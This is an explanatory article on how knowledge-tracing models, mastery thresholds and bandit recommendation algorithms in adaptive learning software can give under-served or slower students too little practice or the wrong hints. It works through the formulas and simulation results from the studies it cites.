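# Bias in AI-driven personalised learning: why under-served students can gain less from adaptive assessment and recommendation

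## How do adaptive learning systems work, and what counts as bias in them?

An adaptive learning system is software that estimates what a student knows and uses that estimate to choose the next exercise, hint or lesson. Intelligent tutoring systems are an early and much-studied kind that appeared in the late 1970s. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto reported in *Modeling Student Knowledge* (2000) that by the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 schools in 14 American states were using a family of these systems, the Cognitive Tutors, to teach algebra and geometry.

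Developers have often hoped that this software would narrow the gaps between groups of students. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, mention the wish to bring something like one-on-one tutoring to far more learners. But the software's estimates, and often the choices that follow from them, are based on the records of earlier students. A student who differs from those earlier students may get a wrong estimate, and as a result may get unsuitable work or too little practice. The evidence is mixed on whether students who already have less access to good schooling gain less from the software.

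### One student's path through a maths program

For example, an eleven-year-old named Rosa might start a unit on fractions in an adaptive learning program. The program divides the unit into small skills, such as finding a common denominator or simplifying a result, and opens with a short diagnostic test. It uses her answers to make a first estimate of how well she knows each skill, then picks an exercise that practises a skill with a low estimate. When Rosa answers or asks for a hint, the program updates its estimate. Once the estimate for every skill has passed a set level, practice stops and the next unit begins.

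The Cognitive Tutors run two processes at once. The first, model tracing, compares each step the student takes with the steps a built-in expert system would take on the same problem, accepts a match and flags anything else. Students can request hints at three levels: a reminder of the goal, general advice on reaching it, and finally the exact thing to do. The second process, knowledge tracing, accumulates evidence across problems and determines how much practice the student gets. There is no separate diagnostic test, because each section opens with a small fixed set of required problems, and the program uses the student's errors on them to adjust its model to her. No exam confirms the decision to stop, either. Combining assessment with practice saves time, but it also means that nothing inside the program catches a wrong estimate.

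Some programs act on their estimates more drastically. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) gives the example of software that skips a module, with or without telling the student, because it predicts she has already mastered it.

Scoring rules also affect a student's record. In the classic method, only the first attempt at a question counts, and a request for help usually counts as a wrong answer, according to the teaching guide *KT Learning Lab 1*. If Rosa speaks Spanish at home and opens a hint because she does not know the word "denominator", her record shows a wrong answer on fractions.

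### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing uses a student's past answers to estimate her mastery of a skill or her chance of answering the next question correctly. Its classic form is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson (1994) introduced in *Knowledge tracing*. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, still count BKT among the most widely used student models.

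BKT treats a skill as something a student either knows or does not know, with nothing in between. Each skill has four numbers:

- $P(L_0)$, initial knowledge: the probability that a student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- $P(T)$, learning: the probability that a student who does not know the skill acquires it at any one practice opportunity.
- $P(G)$, guessing: the probability of a correct answer from a student who does not know the skill.
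- $P(S)$, slipping: the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does know it.

Write $P(L)$ for the current estimate that the student knows the skill. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)\,(1-P(S))}{P(L)\,(1-P(S)) + (1-P(L))\,P(G)}$$

and after an incorrect one

$$P(L \mid \text{incorrect}) = \frac{P(L)\,P(S)}{P(L)\,P(S) + (1-P(L))\,(1-P(G))}.$$

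The learning step then allows for the chance that the student picked up the skill while working on the question:

$$P(L_{\text{new}}) = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + \bigl(1-P(L \mid \text{answer})\bigr)\,P(T).$$

*BEAGLE* (2026), a project that simulates learners, uses a standard set of values from earlier work: 0.10 for initial knowledge, 0.25 for learning, 0.20 for guessing and 0.05 for slipping. Suppose Rosa's program uses these values and her first answer is correct. The first step gives (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.095 / 0.275, or about 0.345. The learning step adds a quarter of the remaining 0.655, so one correct answer raises the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.509.

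An error at the start would have cut the estimate from 0.10 to 0.007, and the learning step would then have raised it to 0.255. The estimate ends higher than it began even though she got the question wrong, because the model credits every attempt with the same chance of learning, whatever the answer. Here is how the estimate develops if Rosa gets the first question right, the second wrong and the next two right:

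| Answer | Estimate before | After the evidence | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct | 0.100 | 0.345 | 0.509 |
| 2. Incorrect | 0.509 | 0.061 | 0.296 |
| 3. Correct | 0.296 | 0.666 | 0.749 |
| 4. Correct | 0.749 | 0.934 | 0.951 |

The mastery threshold is the estimated probability of knowing a skill at which the system stops giving practice. The Cognitive Tutors set it at 0.95, the usual choice, and Rosa barely passes it on her fourth answer. According to the model, a student who stops at exactly 0.95 has a one in twenty chance of not knowing the skill, but that figure holds only if the four numbers fit her. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) describes a simpler rule that some platforms use, in which practice continues until the student gets a fixed number of questions right in a row. The ASSISTments system requires three, which would have kept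 Rosa working for at least one more question.

Developers fit the four numbers in advance, for each skill, to the full records of other students who have already worked through the material, whom Corbett and colleagues call a "representative group". Corbett and colleagues' tutors then adjust the numbers to the individual with four weights, which they estimate from each student's errors on the required problems. The standard model has no such weights, so Rosa's answers change the estimate of her knowledge but never the rates of guessing, slipping and learning that the program uses to interpret them.

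Later models relax some of these assumptions. One extension adds a probability of forgetting, which the original sets to zero. Deep knowledge tracing, from 2015, replaces the four numbers with a neural network that tracks many skills at once. Such networks often predict answers better than classic BKT. However, Pradhan and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks on several datasets once BKT includes forgetting, and that the networks offer little insight into how a student is learning.

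### Measuring how well a model predicts

Nobody can look inside Rosa's head and check whether she knows how to add fractions. Researchers therefore test these models on something they can observe, her next answer. BKT predicts a correct one with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(L)\,(1-P(S)) + (1-P(L))\,P(G),$$

which after her first answer comes to 0.509 × 0.95 + 0.491 × 0.20, or about 0.58.

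A common score for such predictions is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a model made predictions for five answers. The three that turned out correct had predictions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two incorrect ones had 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher prediction in all but one, 0.4 against 0.6. AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

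AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding 0.09 to all five leaves it at 0.83. A model can therefore overestimate every student in one group and still have the same AUC for that group as for any other. ABROCA, which measures the area between two groups' ROC curves, has the same limitation. But whether a student reaches the mastery threshold depends on the level of the estimate, so an error that doesn't affect AUC may end a student's practice too soon.

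Another weakness of BKT, which Pradhan and colleagues call well known, is that different sets of parameter values can explain the same answers equally well. Two versions of the model may predict Rosa's next answer with equal accuracy but give different estimates of whether she has mastered the skill.

### Algorithmic bias, the prediction gap and the benefit gap

"Bias" has several meanings in this literature. Statisticians use it to mean systematic error, so a model that overestimates every student by the same amount is biased. Other writers use it only for unjust discrimination. *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a widely used review by Baker and Hawn, adopts a working definition that is narrower than everyday usage and easier to test: bias exists where "model performance is substantially better or worse across mutually exclusive groups". By this definition, a model can be biased without anyone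 intending to discriminate. The definition covers only the model, because Baker and Hawn deliberately leave aside the design of lessons and of the wider system, which they regard as a much broader topic.

Even under that definition, measures of performance can conflict. One reasonable requirement is that, in every group, 80% of students with an estimate of 0.8 know the skill. Another is that the average estimate for students who know the skill is the same in every group, and so is the average for students who do not. Baker and Hawn cite a result by Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) that no model can meet all of these requirements at once unless it predicts perfectly or the skill is equally common in every group. Since a skill is seldom equally common in groups with unequal schooling, an auditor has to choose which kind of error matters most.

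A *prediction gap* is a difference between groups of students in how accurately a model predicts their answers, and a *benefit gap* is a difference in how much they learn because of the system. Most audits measure prediction gaps, though parents and schools presumably care about benefit gaps. Either gap can exist without the other.

Suppose a program predicts the answers of native English speakers and recent immigrants with the same AUC, 0.75, but gives hints only in English. A native speaker who is stuck reads the hint and learns from it. An immigrant student who cannot follow the hint keeps making errors, and the model keeps predicting them correctly. Native speakers therefore benefit much more from the program, even though its predictions are equally accurate for both groups. Holstein and Doroudi list English-only hints among several sources of unequal results that are unrelated to the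 model's accuracy.

Suppose a program's AUC is 0.78 for city students and 0.68 for rural students. If the exercises come in a fixed order, and the poorer predictions all concern skills for which the estimate varies between 0.2 and 0.6, the errors do not change any decisions. The rural student gets another exercise, just as she would with a perfect estimate, and both groups may learn the same amount. Prediction errors do harm when they change what a student is given, which under a threshold rule happens mainly when the estimate is near the threshold.

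The definition of a benefit gap includes the words "because of the system", so measuring the gap requires comparing students who use the system with students who don't. Suppose a district introduces a program in half its schools, chosen at random. Over the year, students from richer families gain 12 points with the program and 8 without it, while students from poorer families gain 10 with it and 5 without. The richer students learned more, but the program added 4 points for them and 5 for the poorer students. Someone who looked only at the classrooms with the program would wrongly conclude that it helped the richer students more.

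### Which students are under-served?

Under-served students belong to groups that have had less access to good schooling or technology, for example because of poverty, disability, language or location. The term describes what students have been given, and many of them do well. On the PISA 2025 test of 15-year-olds, 37% of socio-economically disadvantaged students in OECD countries were low performers in science, against 12% of advantaged students, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The other 63% of disadvantaged students scored above the low-performance line. Socio-economic status accounted for 12% of the variation in science scores within countries. In Estonia, 11.7% of disadvantaged students scored in the country's top quarter, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *PISA 2025 Estonia results summary* (2026).

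Minority status and poverty also overlap only partly. Across 29 OECD countries, 41% of immigrant students were disadvantaged, compared with 21% of other students. After the OECD adjusted for socio-economic status and home language, immigrant students outscored other students in science in 13 education systems and did about equally well in another 10.

These distinctions matter for software because each group faces different obstacles. A student with low prior scores may simply need more exercises. A blind student with excellent scores needs a program that works with a screen reader. A poor student's only difficulty with the program may be that she shares a computer with two brothers. So evidence that a system helps low scorers does not show that it helps poor students, and a system that works well for poor students on average may still fail those who have a disability.

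Researchers sometimes use one characteristic as a proxy for another. Doroudi and Brunskill, for example, simulate slow and fast learners and suggest that learning speed could stand in for disadvantage. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, so their results may not hold for a particular group of real students. The law also doesn't settle which groups to examine. Baker and Hawn point out that an audit limited to legally protected categories would miss groups such as rural students and the children of military families.

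### What would a fair result be?

An adaptive program treats students differently by design, so its fairness has to be judged by results rather than by identical treatment. There are two competing standards for this. Under *equal final knowledge*, a program is fair if all groups end up knowing the same amount. Under *equal improvement*, it is fair if all groups gain the same amount, wherever they began. If one group starts at 60 points and another at 40, and both gain 15, they finish at 75 and 55. This meets the second standard but leaves the gap unchanged. For both groups to finish at 75, the lower group would have to gain 35 points.

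Kizilcec and Lee call equal benefit "equality", and reserve "equity" for cases where the group that started lower benefits more and the gap closes. But *Conceptions of Educational Equity* (Levinson, Geron and Brighouse, 2022) lists at least five current meanings of "equity", including equal outcomes and equal growth. Two researchers can therefore look at the same scores and disagree about whether a program was equitable only because they define the word differently.

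Doroudi and Brunskill opt for equal final knowledge, but say that this is a value judgement that others may reject. They accept that slower learners may need more time, so long as they reach the same level. The mastery threshold reflects much the same idea, since it sets one standard for everyone and lets the amount of practice vary. But a student who spends twice as long on each skill may know the skills she has finished as well as her classmates do, and have finished half as many by June. Doroudi and Brunskill acknowledge that with a sequence of skills, one would have to consider both how many a student learns and how thoroughly.

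Adaptivity by itself favours neither standard. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) notes that recommendation methods typically try to raise the expected final outcome, while adaptive tests try to make the estimate of ability more precise. Neither goal takes account of differences between groups, and according to the commentary, these methods should have no systematic effect on existing gaps.

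A gap can also narrow because the higher-scoring group does worse, which is called levelling down. Between 2022 and 2025, the gap in PISA science scores between advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed across OECD countries because advantaged students' scores fell by 8 points while disadvantaged students' scores did not change. The fall may be partly an artefact of measurement. Pedro (2026), in *One of the most striking conclusions from PISA 2025 may be wrong!*, reports an analysis by Marc Colomer and colleagues that attributes much of the apparent fall to a change in how the survey measured home possessions. If the fall was real, it is an example of levelling down. Anyone who judges an adaptive program by the gap alone would count such a result as a success.

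## Why can one model for all students stop slower learners too early?

When Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), they noticed that its four numbers, averaged over a whole group of students, suited neither above-average nor below-average students. Above-average students did more exercises than necessary and scored higher on the final test than the model predicted. Below-average students made more errors and so got more exercises than their classmates, but they still got "less remedial practice than they need" and scored lower than predicted (quoted in Doroudi and Brunskill).

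Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994) explain in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* that a model overestimates what a slower learner knows if it gives her the average chance of picking up the skill at each exercise. Her errors lower the estimate and bring her more exercises, but fewer than a model with her own learning rate would give her. The model also overestimates a student who guesses well, because she makes few errors.

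In an earlier study, the same group had students practise programming until the estimate for every rule passed 0.95. Students who had made more errors in practice still tended to score much lower on the test (the correlation was −0.64). If the students had really mastered the rules, their practice errors should have been only weakly related to their test scores.

### Simulated fast and slow learners

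A simulation can record which students lacked the skill when practice stopped. Doroudi and Brunskill created two kinds of simulated student who learn exactly as BKT assumes. Both start without the skill, guess correctly 20% of the time before learning it and slip 20% of the time afterwards. A fast learner has a 30% chance of learning the skill at each exercise and so needs 3.3 exercises on average. A slow learner has a 5% chance and needs an average of 20.

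They fitted one BKT model to 200 students who were equally likely to be fast or slow learners and who each did 20 exercises. The fitted guess rate (0.209) and slip rate (0.203) were close to the true values for both groups. But the fitted learning rate, 0.096, was almost twice the slow learners' rate and about a third of the fast learners'. They used this pooled model, with a mastery threshold of 0.95, to decide when to stop practice for 5,000 students of each kind. For comparison, they repeated the test with each group's true parameters, and with rules that require several correct answers in a row.

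| Rule for stopping practice | Slow learners who stopped without the skill | Fast learners who stopped without the skill | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled BKT model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| BKT with each group's true numbers | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

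"Extra exercises" are those that students did after they had already learned the skill. Under the pooled model, slow learners were about 18 times as likely as fast learners to move on without having learned the skill. But only 2.9% of students across both groups did so, less than the 5% that a threshold of 0.95 allows. A developer who checked only the overall figure would conclude that the model was working as intended.

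With the true numbers, the gap falls from 5.2 percentage points to 1. Doroudi and Brunskill do not regard the remaining 1-point gap as systematic, because at some learning rates the slow learners do slightly better than the fast ones. But 1.7 points of the 4.2-point reduction arise because the fast learners, who now do fewer unnecessary exercises, stop too early more often. Both groups still stay within the 5% limit.

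### How a run of correct answers ends practice

The BKT formulas show where the pooled model goes wrong. Here are the estimates after each answer for a student who gets every question right from the start:

| Correct answers so far | Pooled model | Slow learners' own model | Fast learners' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
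| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 5 | (stopped) | 0.96 | (stopped) |

After four correct answers, the pooled estimate of the probability that a student has the skill is 0.97, so practice stops. This is the right time for a fast learner to stop. For a slow learner, the correct probability is 0.84, so 16 out of 100 slow learners with this record do not have the skill. With a model for slow learners only, they would have had to answer a fifth question.

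Only about 8 in 1,000 slow learners begin with four correct answers, but the pooled model also stops too early after more common sequences. Suppose a slow learner starts with several wrong answers, then gets one right, one wrong and three right. The pooled estimate is now 0.96, so practice stops, while her own model would give 0.92 and practice would continue.

Slow learners also have more chances to pass by guessing. A student without the skill has a 0.8% chance of guessing any three particular questions correctly (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A fast learner usually acquires the skill before such a streak can happen. A slow learner spends 20 exercises on average without the skill, and correct guesses on any three in a row could end her practice. This explains why the three-in-a-row rule, which uses no fitted model but applies the same standard to every student, does worst in the simulation, with 10.3%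 of slow learners moving on too early.

Requiring five correct answers in a row almost removes the problem, but it gives every student about ten unnecessary exercises per skill instead of four or five. Developers can't easily tell in advance how long the streak should be. Doroudi and Brunskill mention that Khan Academy, a free learning website, once required ten in a row. Even then, students who had taken longer to reach that streak were more likely to get the next question wrong.

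The pooled model was nevertheless much better than giving everyone the same amount of practice. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, repeated the simulation and found that slow learners did about 24 exercises under the pooled model and fast learners about 8. If everyone did 24 exercises instead, both groups would be worse off, because 29% of slow learners would finish without the skill ($0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$) and fast learners would do three times as much work. Doroudi and Brunskill calculate that a fixed amount of practice would have to include about 46 unnecessary exercises per student on average to get the gap as low as the pooled model did, compared with about 5 under the pooled model.

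### When learning is gradual

So far the simulated students have learned the way BKT assumes, all at once. Many skills probably improve little by little. The additive factor model (AFM) describes this kind of learning. It gives the probability that a student answers exercise number $i$ correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta+\gamma i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the student's ability, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the skill and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. There is no moment at which the student "has" the skill, only a rising chance of success.

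In a second simulation, Doroudi and Brunskill let students learn this way. They set $\beta$ to zero, drew abilities from a normal distribution with mean −2, and gave slow learners a $\gamma$ of 0.05 and fast learners one of 0.1. A student of average ability starts by answering about 12% of exercises correctly. She reaches 80% after about 68 exercises if she is a slow learner and about 34 if she is a fast one.

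They then fitted BKT to data from these students. BKT has only two states with which to describe a gradual rise, and the result was a slip rate of 0.41 in the pooled model. In other words, the model assumes that a student who has mastered the skill still gets 41% of questions wrong. It can therefore reach an estimate of 0.95 for a student who answers little more than half the questions correctly. The table gives the students' actual chance of answering the next question correctly when practice stopped:

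| Rule for stopping practice | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled BKT model | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate BKT models for slow and fast learners | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Three correct in a row | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| AFM, fitted to each student | 0.955 | 0.962 |

Fitting a separate Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) model to each group leaves the gap at 0.11 and makes both groups slightly worse off. Even with the best-fitting parameters for each group, BKT is the wrong kind of model for these students. Requiring five correct answers in a row raises everyone's accuracy but still leaves a gap of 0.09.

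The last row comes from a program that re-estimates each student's ability and learning rate after every answer, using only that student's answers. It stops when the estimated chance of success has been at least 0.95 on three successive exercises. Both groups reach the target, which is perhaps unsurprising because here the program uses the same model that generated the data. So Doroudi and Brunskill also tried it on the all-at-once learners from the first simulation, lowering the target to 0.8 because those students' chance of success never exceeds it. Only 0.2% of slow learners and 0.02% of fast learners stopped without having learned the skill. But for that one skill, fast learners did 9.7 unnecessary exercises and slow learners did 19.4, almost four times as many as slow learners did under the pooled model.

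A model of the wrong form does not always disadvantage weaker students. Holstein and Doroudi say researchers should examine case by case whether it does.

### A model that adjusts to each student

Separate models for slow and fast learners also require the program to know in advance which kind of student it is dealing with. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose a way around this, which they call Bayesian-Bayesian knowledge tracing. The program starts with several candidate sets of the four BKT numbers and gives each set a weight. After every answer, it raises the weight of the sets that made the answer likely and lowers the weight of the others. Its estimate of the student's knowledge is the weighted average

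$$P(L) = \sum_k w_k \, P_k(L), \qquad w_k \propto w_k^{\text{start}} \times P(\text{all answers so far} \mid \text{set } k)$$

where $P_k(L)$ is the ordinary BKT estimate using set $k$.

Suppose we give equal starting weights to two candidate sets of numbers, those for the slow and fast learners in the first simulation. A new student then gets four questions right. The probability of this is 0.038 for a fast learner and 0.008 for a slow learner, so the weight on the fast set rises to 0.82. The combined estimate is 0.82 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.84, or 0.96, and practice stops. On a first skill, a slow learner with a lucky start is therefore no better protected from stopping too early than under the pooled model.

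The advantage comes after the first skill, because each student's weights carry over from one skill to the next. A student who needed 30 exercises for her first skill starts the second with most of the weight on the slow set. This assumes that a student learns every skill at the same rate.

Tschiatschek and colleagues' simulations follow this pattern. With one skill to teach, slow learners acquired it in 94.5% of cases, against 95.0% under the pooled model. With 20 skills, slow learners acquired 96.7% of them, up from 94.5% under the pooled model, and did 493 exercises instead of 467. Fast learners also acquired 96.7%, down from 99.7%, and did 120 exercises instead of 170. This closed the gap between the groups, but more than half of the change came from fast learners acquiring fewer skills. Whether they were worse off depends on how one values the 50 exercises they saved. Tschiatschek and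 colleagues count unnecessary work as a harm, and define an equitable system as one that teaches every student all the skills in the least possible time.

In the same simulation, slow learners learned only 64% of the 20 skills when the model used the fast learners' parameters. This might happen if a developer collected data only from fast learners.

The test of the new method was easy in one respect, because the method's two candidates were the true numbers for the two groups. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore added a third kind of student, whose learning rate of 0.18 matched neither candidate. These students acquired 94.2% of 20 skills in 168 exercises, compared with 97.8% in 184 exercises when the program used their true numbers. This is a fairly good result, but 0.18 lies between the two candidates, and a student slower than the slowest candidate would be a harder case.

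### Equal AUC, unequal teaching

Another simulation by Tschiatschek and colleagues shows why checking predictive accuracy can miss the problem. One group of students guessed correctly 40% of the time and had a learning rate of 0.1, while the other had rates of 20% and 0.3. When each group's model used its true guessing and learning rates, AUC was 0.74 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. This looks like a prediction gap, but both groups acquired about 96% of the skills.

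They then chose a single set of numbers that gave both groups an AUC of 0.67. Under this model, the first group acquired 28.7% of the skills and the second 74.7%.

The single model had a learning rate of 0.65, which implies that most students learn a skill on the first attempt. Two correct answers raise its estimate of mastery above 0.95, but so do six wrong answers in a row, because the model adds so much for learning after each one. Both groups therefore did about three exercises per skill, which was nearly enough for the faster learners, who needed 3.3 on average, but far too few for the slower learners, who needed ten. AUC did not reveal this because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Tschiatschek and colleagues chose these numbers to make the point, so the example proves that equal AUC can hide a large gap in benefit, but not how often this happens.

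### Are real students like the simulated ones?

The slow learners in these simulations take six times as long as the fast ones to learn a skill, but real students may differ much less. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) compares students across many sets of practice data. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 exercises to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the same percentiles of learning rate needed 8 and 7 exercises. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) found the same pattern, with the middle half of students spanning 15.3 percentage points in starting knowledge but only 0.26 points in learning rate.

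According to *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025), such findings suggest that gaps in achievement may largely reflect unequal opportunities to learn. If so, "slow learner" is a poor description of an under-served student, who may simply have started out knowing less. These studies use variants of the AFM, whose learning rate differs from BKT's, so their figures can't be used directly in the simulations. But they suggest that the simulations exaggerate the harm from a pooled learning rate.

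Unequal starting knowledge can cause a smaller error of the same kind. Suppose 40% of students in the pooled data know a skill at the start, but only 10% at one school do. With a learning rate of 0.1 and guess and slip rates of 0.2, three correct answers bring the pooled estimate to 0.98, and practice stops. With the school's own starting value, the estimate would be 0.93. But after three wrong answers, the two estimates are 0.14 and 0.13, so the wrong starting value mainly affects students whose first answers are correct.

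Early experiments with real students also suggest a cause that no choice of model parameters can fix. In their 1994 study, Corbett and colleagues gave each of 20 college students individual weights based on the student's own errors. On the most important test, which covered material the students had practised to mastery, the model predicted that they would get 87% of the exercises right, but they got 76%. The correlation between errors in practice and test scores was −0.63, practically the same as without the weights. The researchers thought some students had probably formed rules that worked in the program but not on the test.

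Later experiments supported this. Corbett and colleagues reported in 2000 that the weaker a student's factual knowledge of the programming language, the more the model overestimated her test score. They then gave one group extra feedback about those facts during practice. Both groups did about 39 problems to reach the threshold, but the group with extra feedback got 96% of the test right, against 86% for the other. With the extra feedback, the share of students who got at least 90% right rose from 50% to 90%. These students needed better explanations, and a stricter threshold would only have given them more problems of the same type.

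In ordinary classrooms, practice may end before students reach the threshold. The university students could take as long as they liked, but high-school classes had a fixed timetable, so the mathematics tutors moved students on after a maximum number of problems. Corbett and colleagues found that at the main research school in Pittsburgh, on average only 18% of students had mastered all the skills in a section when they moved on. A perfect model of each student would have made little difference to the rest unless they also got more time or better help.

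### Do stricter rules help?

The simulations suggest that a higher threshold or a longer streak would protect slow learners. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, one of the largest recent experiments with real students, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues varied the mastery rule in ALEKS, an adaptive program with more than 7 million users. ALEKS awards points for correct answers, with a bonus for consecutive ones, and deducts points for errors. From April 2023 to November 2024, a small random share of topics required either 3 or 5 points for mastery. Students who had to earn 5 points were less likely to forget the topic, but the difference shrank over time. The company has no demographic data on its users, so the experiment can't show whether under-served students gained more from the stricter rule.

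Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested the three-in-a-row rule with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Part of the experiment compared students who had to meet the rule with students who could move on after attempting one question. On the first exercise, the rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions and raised the share who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points. The rule by itself produced no clear gain on a test a week later. Three correct answers in a row evidently did not guarantee lasting knowledge, though the whole intervention lasted only one class period.

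*How Much Mastery Is Enough Mastery* (2025) analysed records of normal use and found that students whose BKT estimate reached 0.98 by the end of a lesson did better in the next lesson than those with lower estimates. That may be because the higher threshold helps, or because stronger students are more likely to reach it.

Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied 12 mastery thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99 to records from four learning platforms and courses, using six models. They compared the quarter of students with the weakest earlier results with the strongest quarter, measuring accuracy on the first five questions after reaching the threshold. Higher thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap. Where the gap seemed to narrow, this was partly because fewer of the weaker students reached the threshold, and those who did were unusually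 successful. In the most unequal case, students in the strongest quarter were 3.26 times as likely to advance as those in the weakest.

The effect of a threshold also depended on the model. On data from the ASSISTments platform, a threshold of 0.80 let students advance in 89% of cases under BKT but in only 11% under deep knowledge tracing. BKT estimates whether a student knows the skill, while deep knowledge tracing estimates whether she will get the next question right, and even a student who knows the skill sometimes slips. If a school's software switched from BKT to deep knowledge tracing but kept the same threshold, it could go from moving weaker students on too early to hardly letting them move on at all.

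## What happens to rare groups when a system learns what to recommend?

A mastery threshold determines only when practice on a skill ends. An adaptive program also has to choose what to show a student next, such as a hint, an exercise or a story, and even experts find it hard to predict which option will work best. Some programs therefore use earlier students' results to learn which option to choose. The risk for a student from a small group is that most of those results come from students outside the group.

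### How a bandit algorithm chooses between two hints

A bandit algorithm tries several options on successive students and shifts towards those that have worked. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must also learn which to play by trying them.

Suppose Rosa's program has two hints for a fractions problem. Hint A is a complete worked example, while hint B gives the first step and asks her for the second. The program counts a hint as successful if the student goes on to finish the homework. Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm, works like this:

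1. For each hint, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the hint's unknown success rate. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, this is typically a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. It starts out flat, so that every success rate is equally plausible, and narrows as results come in.
2. When a student needs a hint, the algorithm draws a random number from each distribution.
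3. It shows the hint with the higher number.
4. It records whether the student finished the homework and updates the distribution for that hint.

Here is how the first few students might fare:

| Student | Chance of getting hint B | Hint shown | Finished the homework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | B | Yes |
| 2 | 67% | A | No |
| 3 | 83% | B | No |
| 4 | 70% | | |

Because the draws are random, the system still sometimes shows the losing hint, in case its early results were bad luck. It does so less often as evidence builds up. If 10 students had seen each hint, and 6 had finished with B and 4 with A, the next student would have an 80% chance of getting B. With 50 students per hint and the same success rates, the chance would be about 98%.

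This version is blind to who the student is. A contextual bandit also uses student characteristics. Li, Yee and colleagues (2023), in *Getting too personal(ized)*, studied one that predicts the chance of success with hint $k$ as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_{0,k}+b_{1,k}x_1+\dots+b_{n,k}x_n)}}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the student has characteristic $i$ and 0 if not, and the weight $b_{i,k}$ describes how much that characteristic changes the prospects of hint $k$. The algorithm keeps a distribution over each weight. For every student, it draws a value for each weight, works out the chance of success with both hints and shows the better one. It can therefore learn that different students need different hints, but it has many more numbers to learn from the same amount of data.

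### When a small group needs a different hint

Li and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated students, so that they knew which option was really best for whom. They varied the size of the minority from 10% to 50% and ran each simulation 1,000 times. The table shows the chance of success in three of their scenarios, with the two options described as hints:

| Scenario | Majority, hint A | Majority, hint B | Minority, hint A | Minority, hint B |
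|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group makes no difference | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Same hint is best for both groups | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Each group needs a different hint | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

In a run of 250 students with a 10% minority, the algorithm has data from only about 25 minority students. When each group needed a different hint, the version without data on group membership gave minority students their best hint only 15% of the time. It had learned from the other 225 or so students that hint B was better, so it showed hint B to 85% of students in both groups.

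With the blind algorithm, about 43% of the minority would succeed (0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 40%), compared with 50% if the program picked hints at random. An algorithm that ignores group membership can therefore leave a group worse off than choosing hints at random would.

When the contextual version used only the one relevant characteristic, it gave minority students their best hint 57% of the time. But designers seldom know in advance which characteristics matter, so Li and colleagues also added some that had no effect. With five characteristics, only one of them relevant, the figure fell to just under half, which is no better than a coin toss but still far better than the blind version.

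Larger groups fared much better. When the two groups were equal in size, the contextual version with one characteristic chose the best hint for 61% of the first 50 of 250 students and 88% of the last 50. With ten characteristics, the figures were 53% and 68%. A program with ten characteristics would therefore have learned hardly anything from a single class of 50.

### When the same hint is best for everyone

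Personalising makes results slightly worse when students don't need different hints. In the scenarios where hint B was best for all, the blind version chose it about 5 or 6 percentage points more often than the contextual version over 250 students. A wrong hint lowers the chance of success by 20 points in most of these scenarios, so with 6 points more wrong hints, about 1 more student in 100 would fail.

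The smaller the group, the less often the contextual version gave its members the best hint, while the blind version did about equally well for groups of any size.

A simpler algorithm that kept separate records for each group would have the same problem. Suppose 12 minority students have tried each of two hints, with true success rates of 40% and 60%. By chance, the worse hint will have at least as many successes as the better one about one time in five. For the majority, with 112 students per hint, this would happen well under 1% of the time. The minority would have done better if the program had given them the hint that worked for everyone else.

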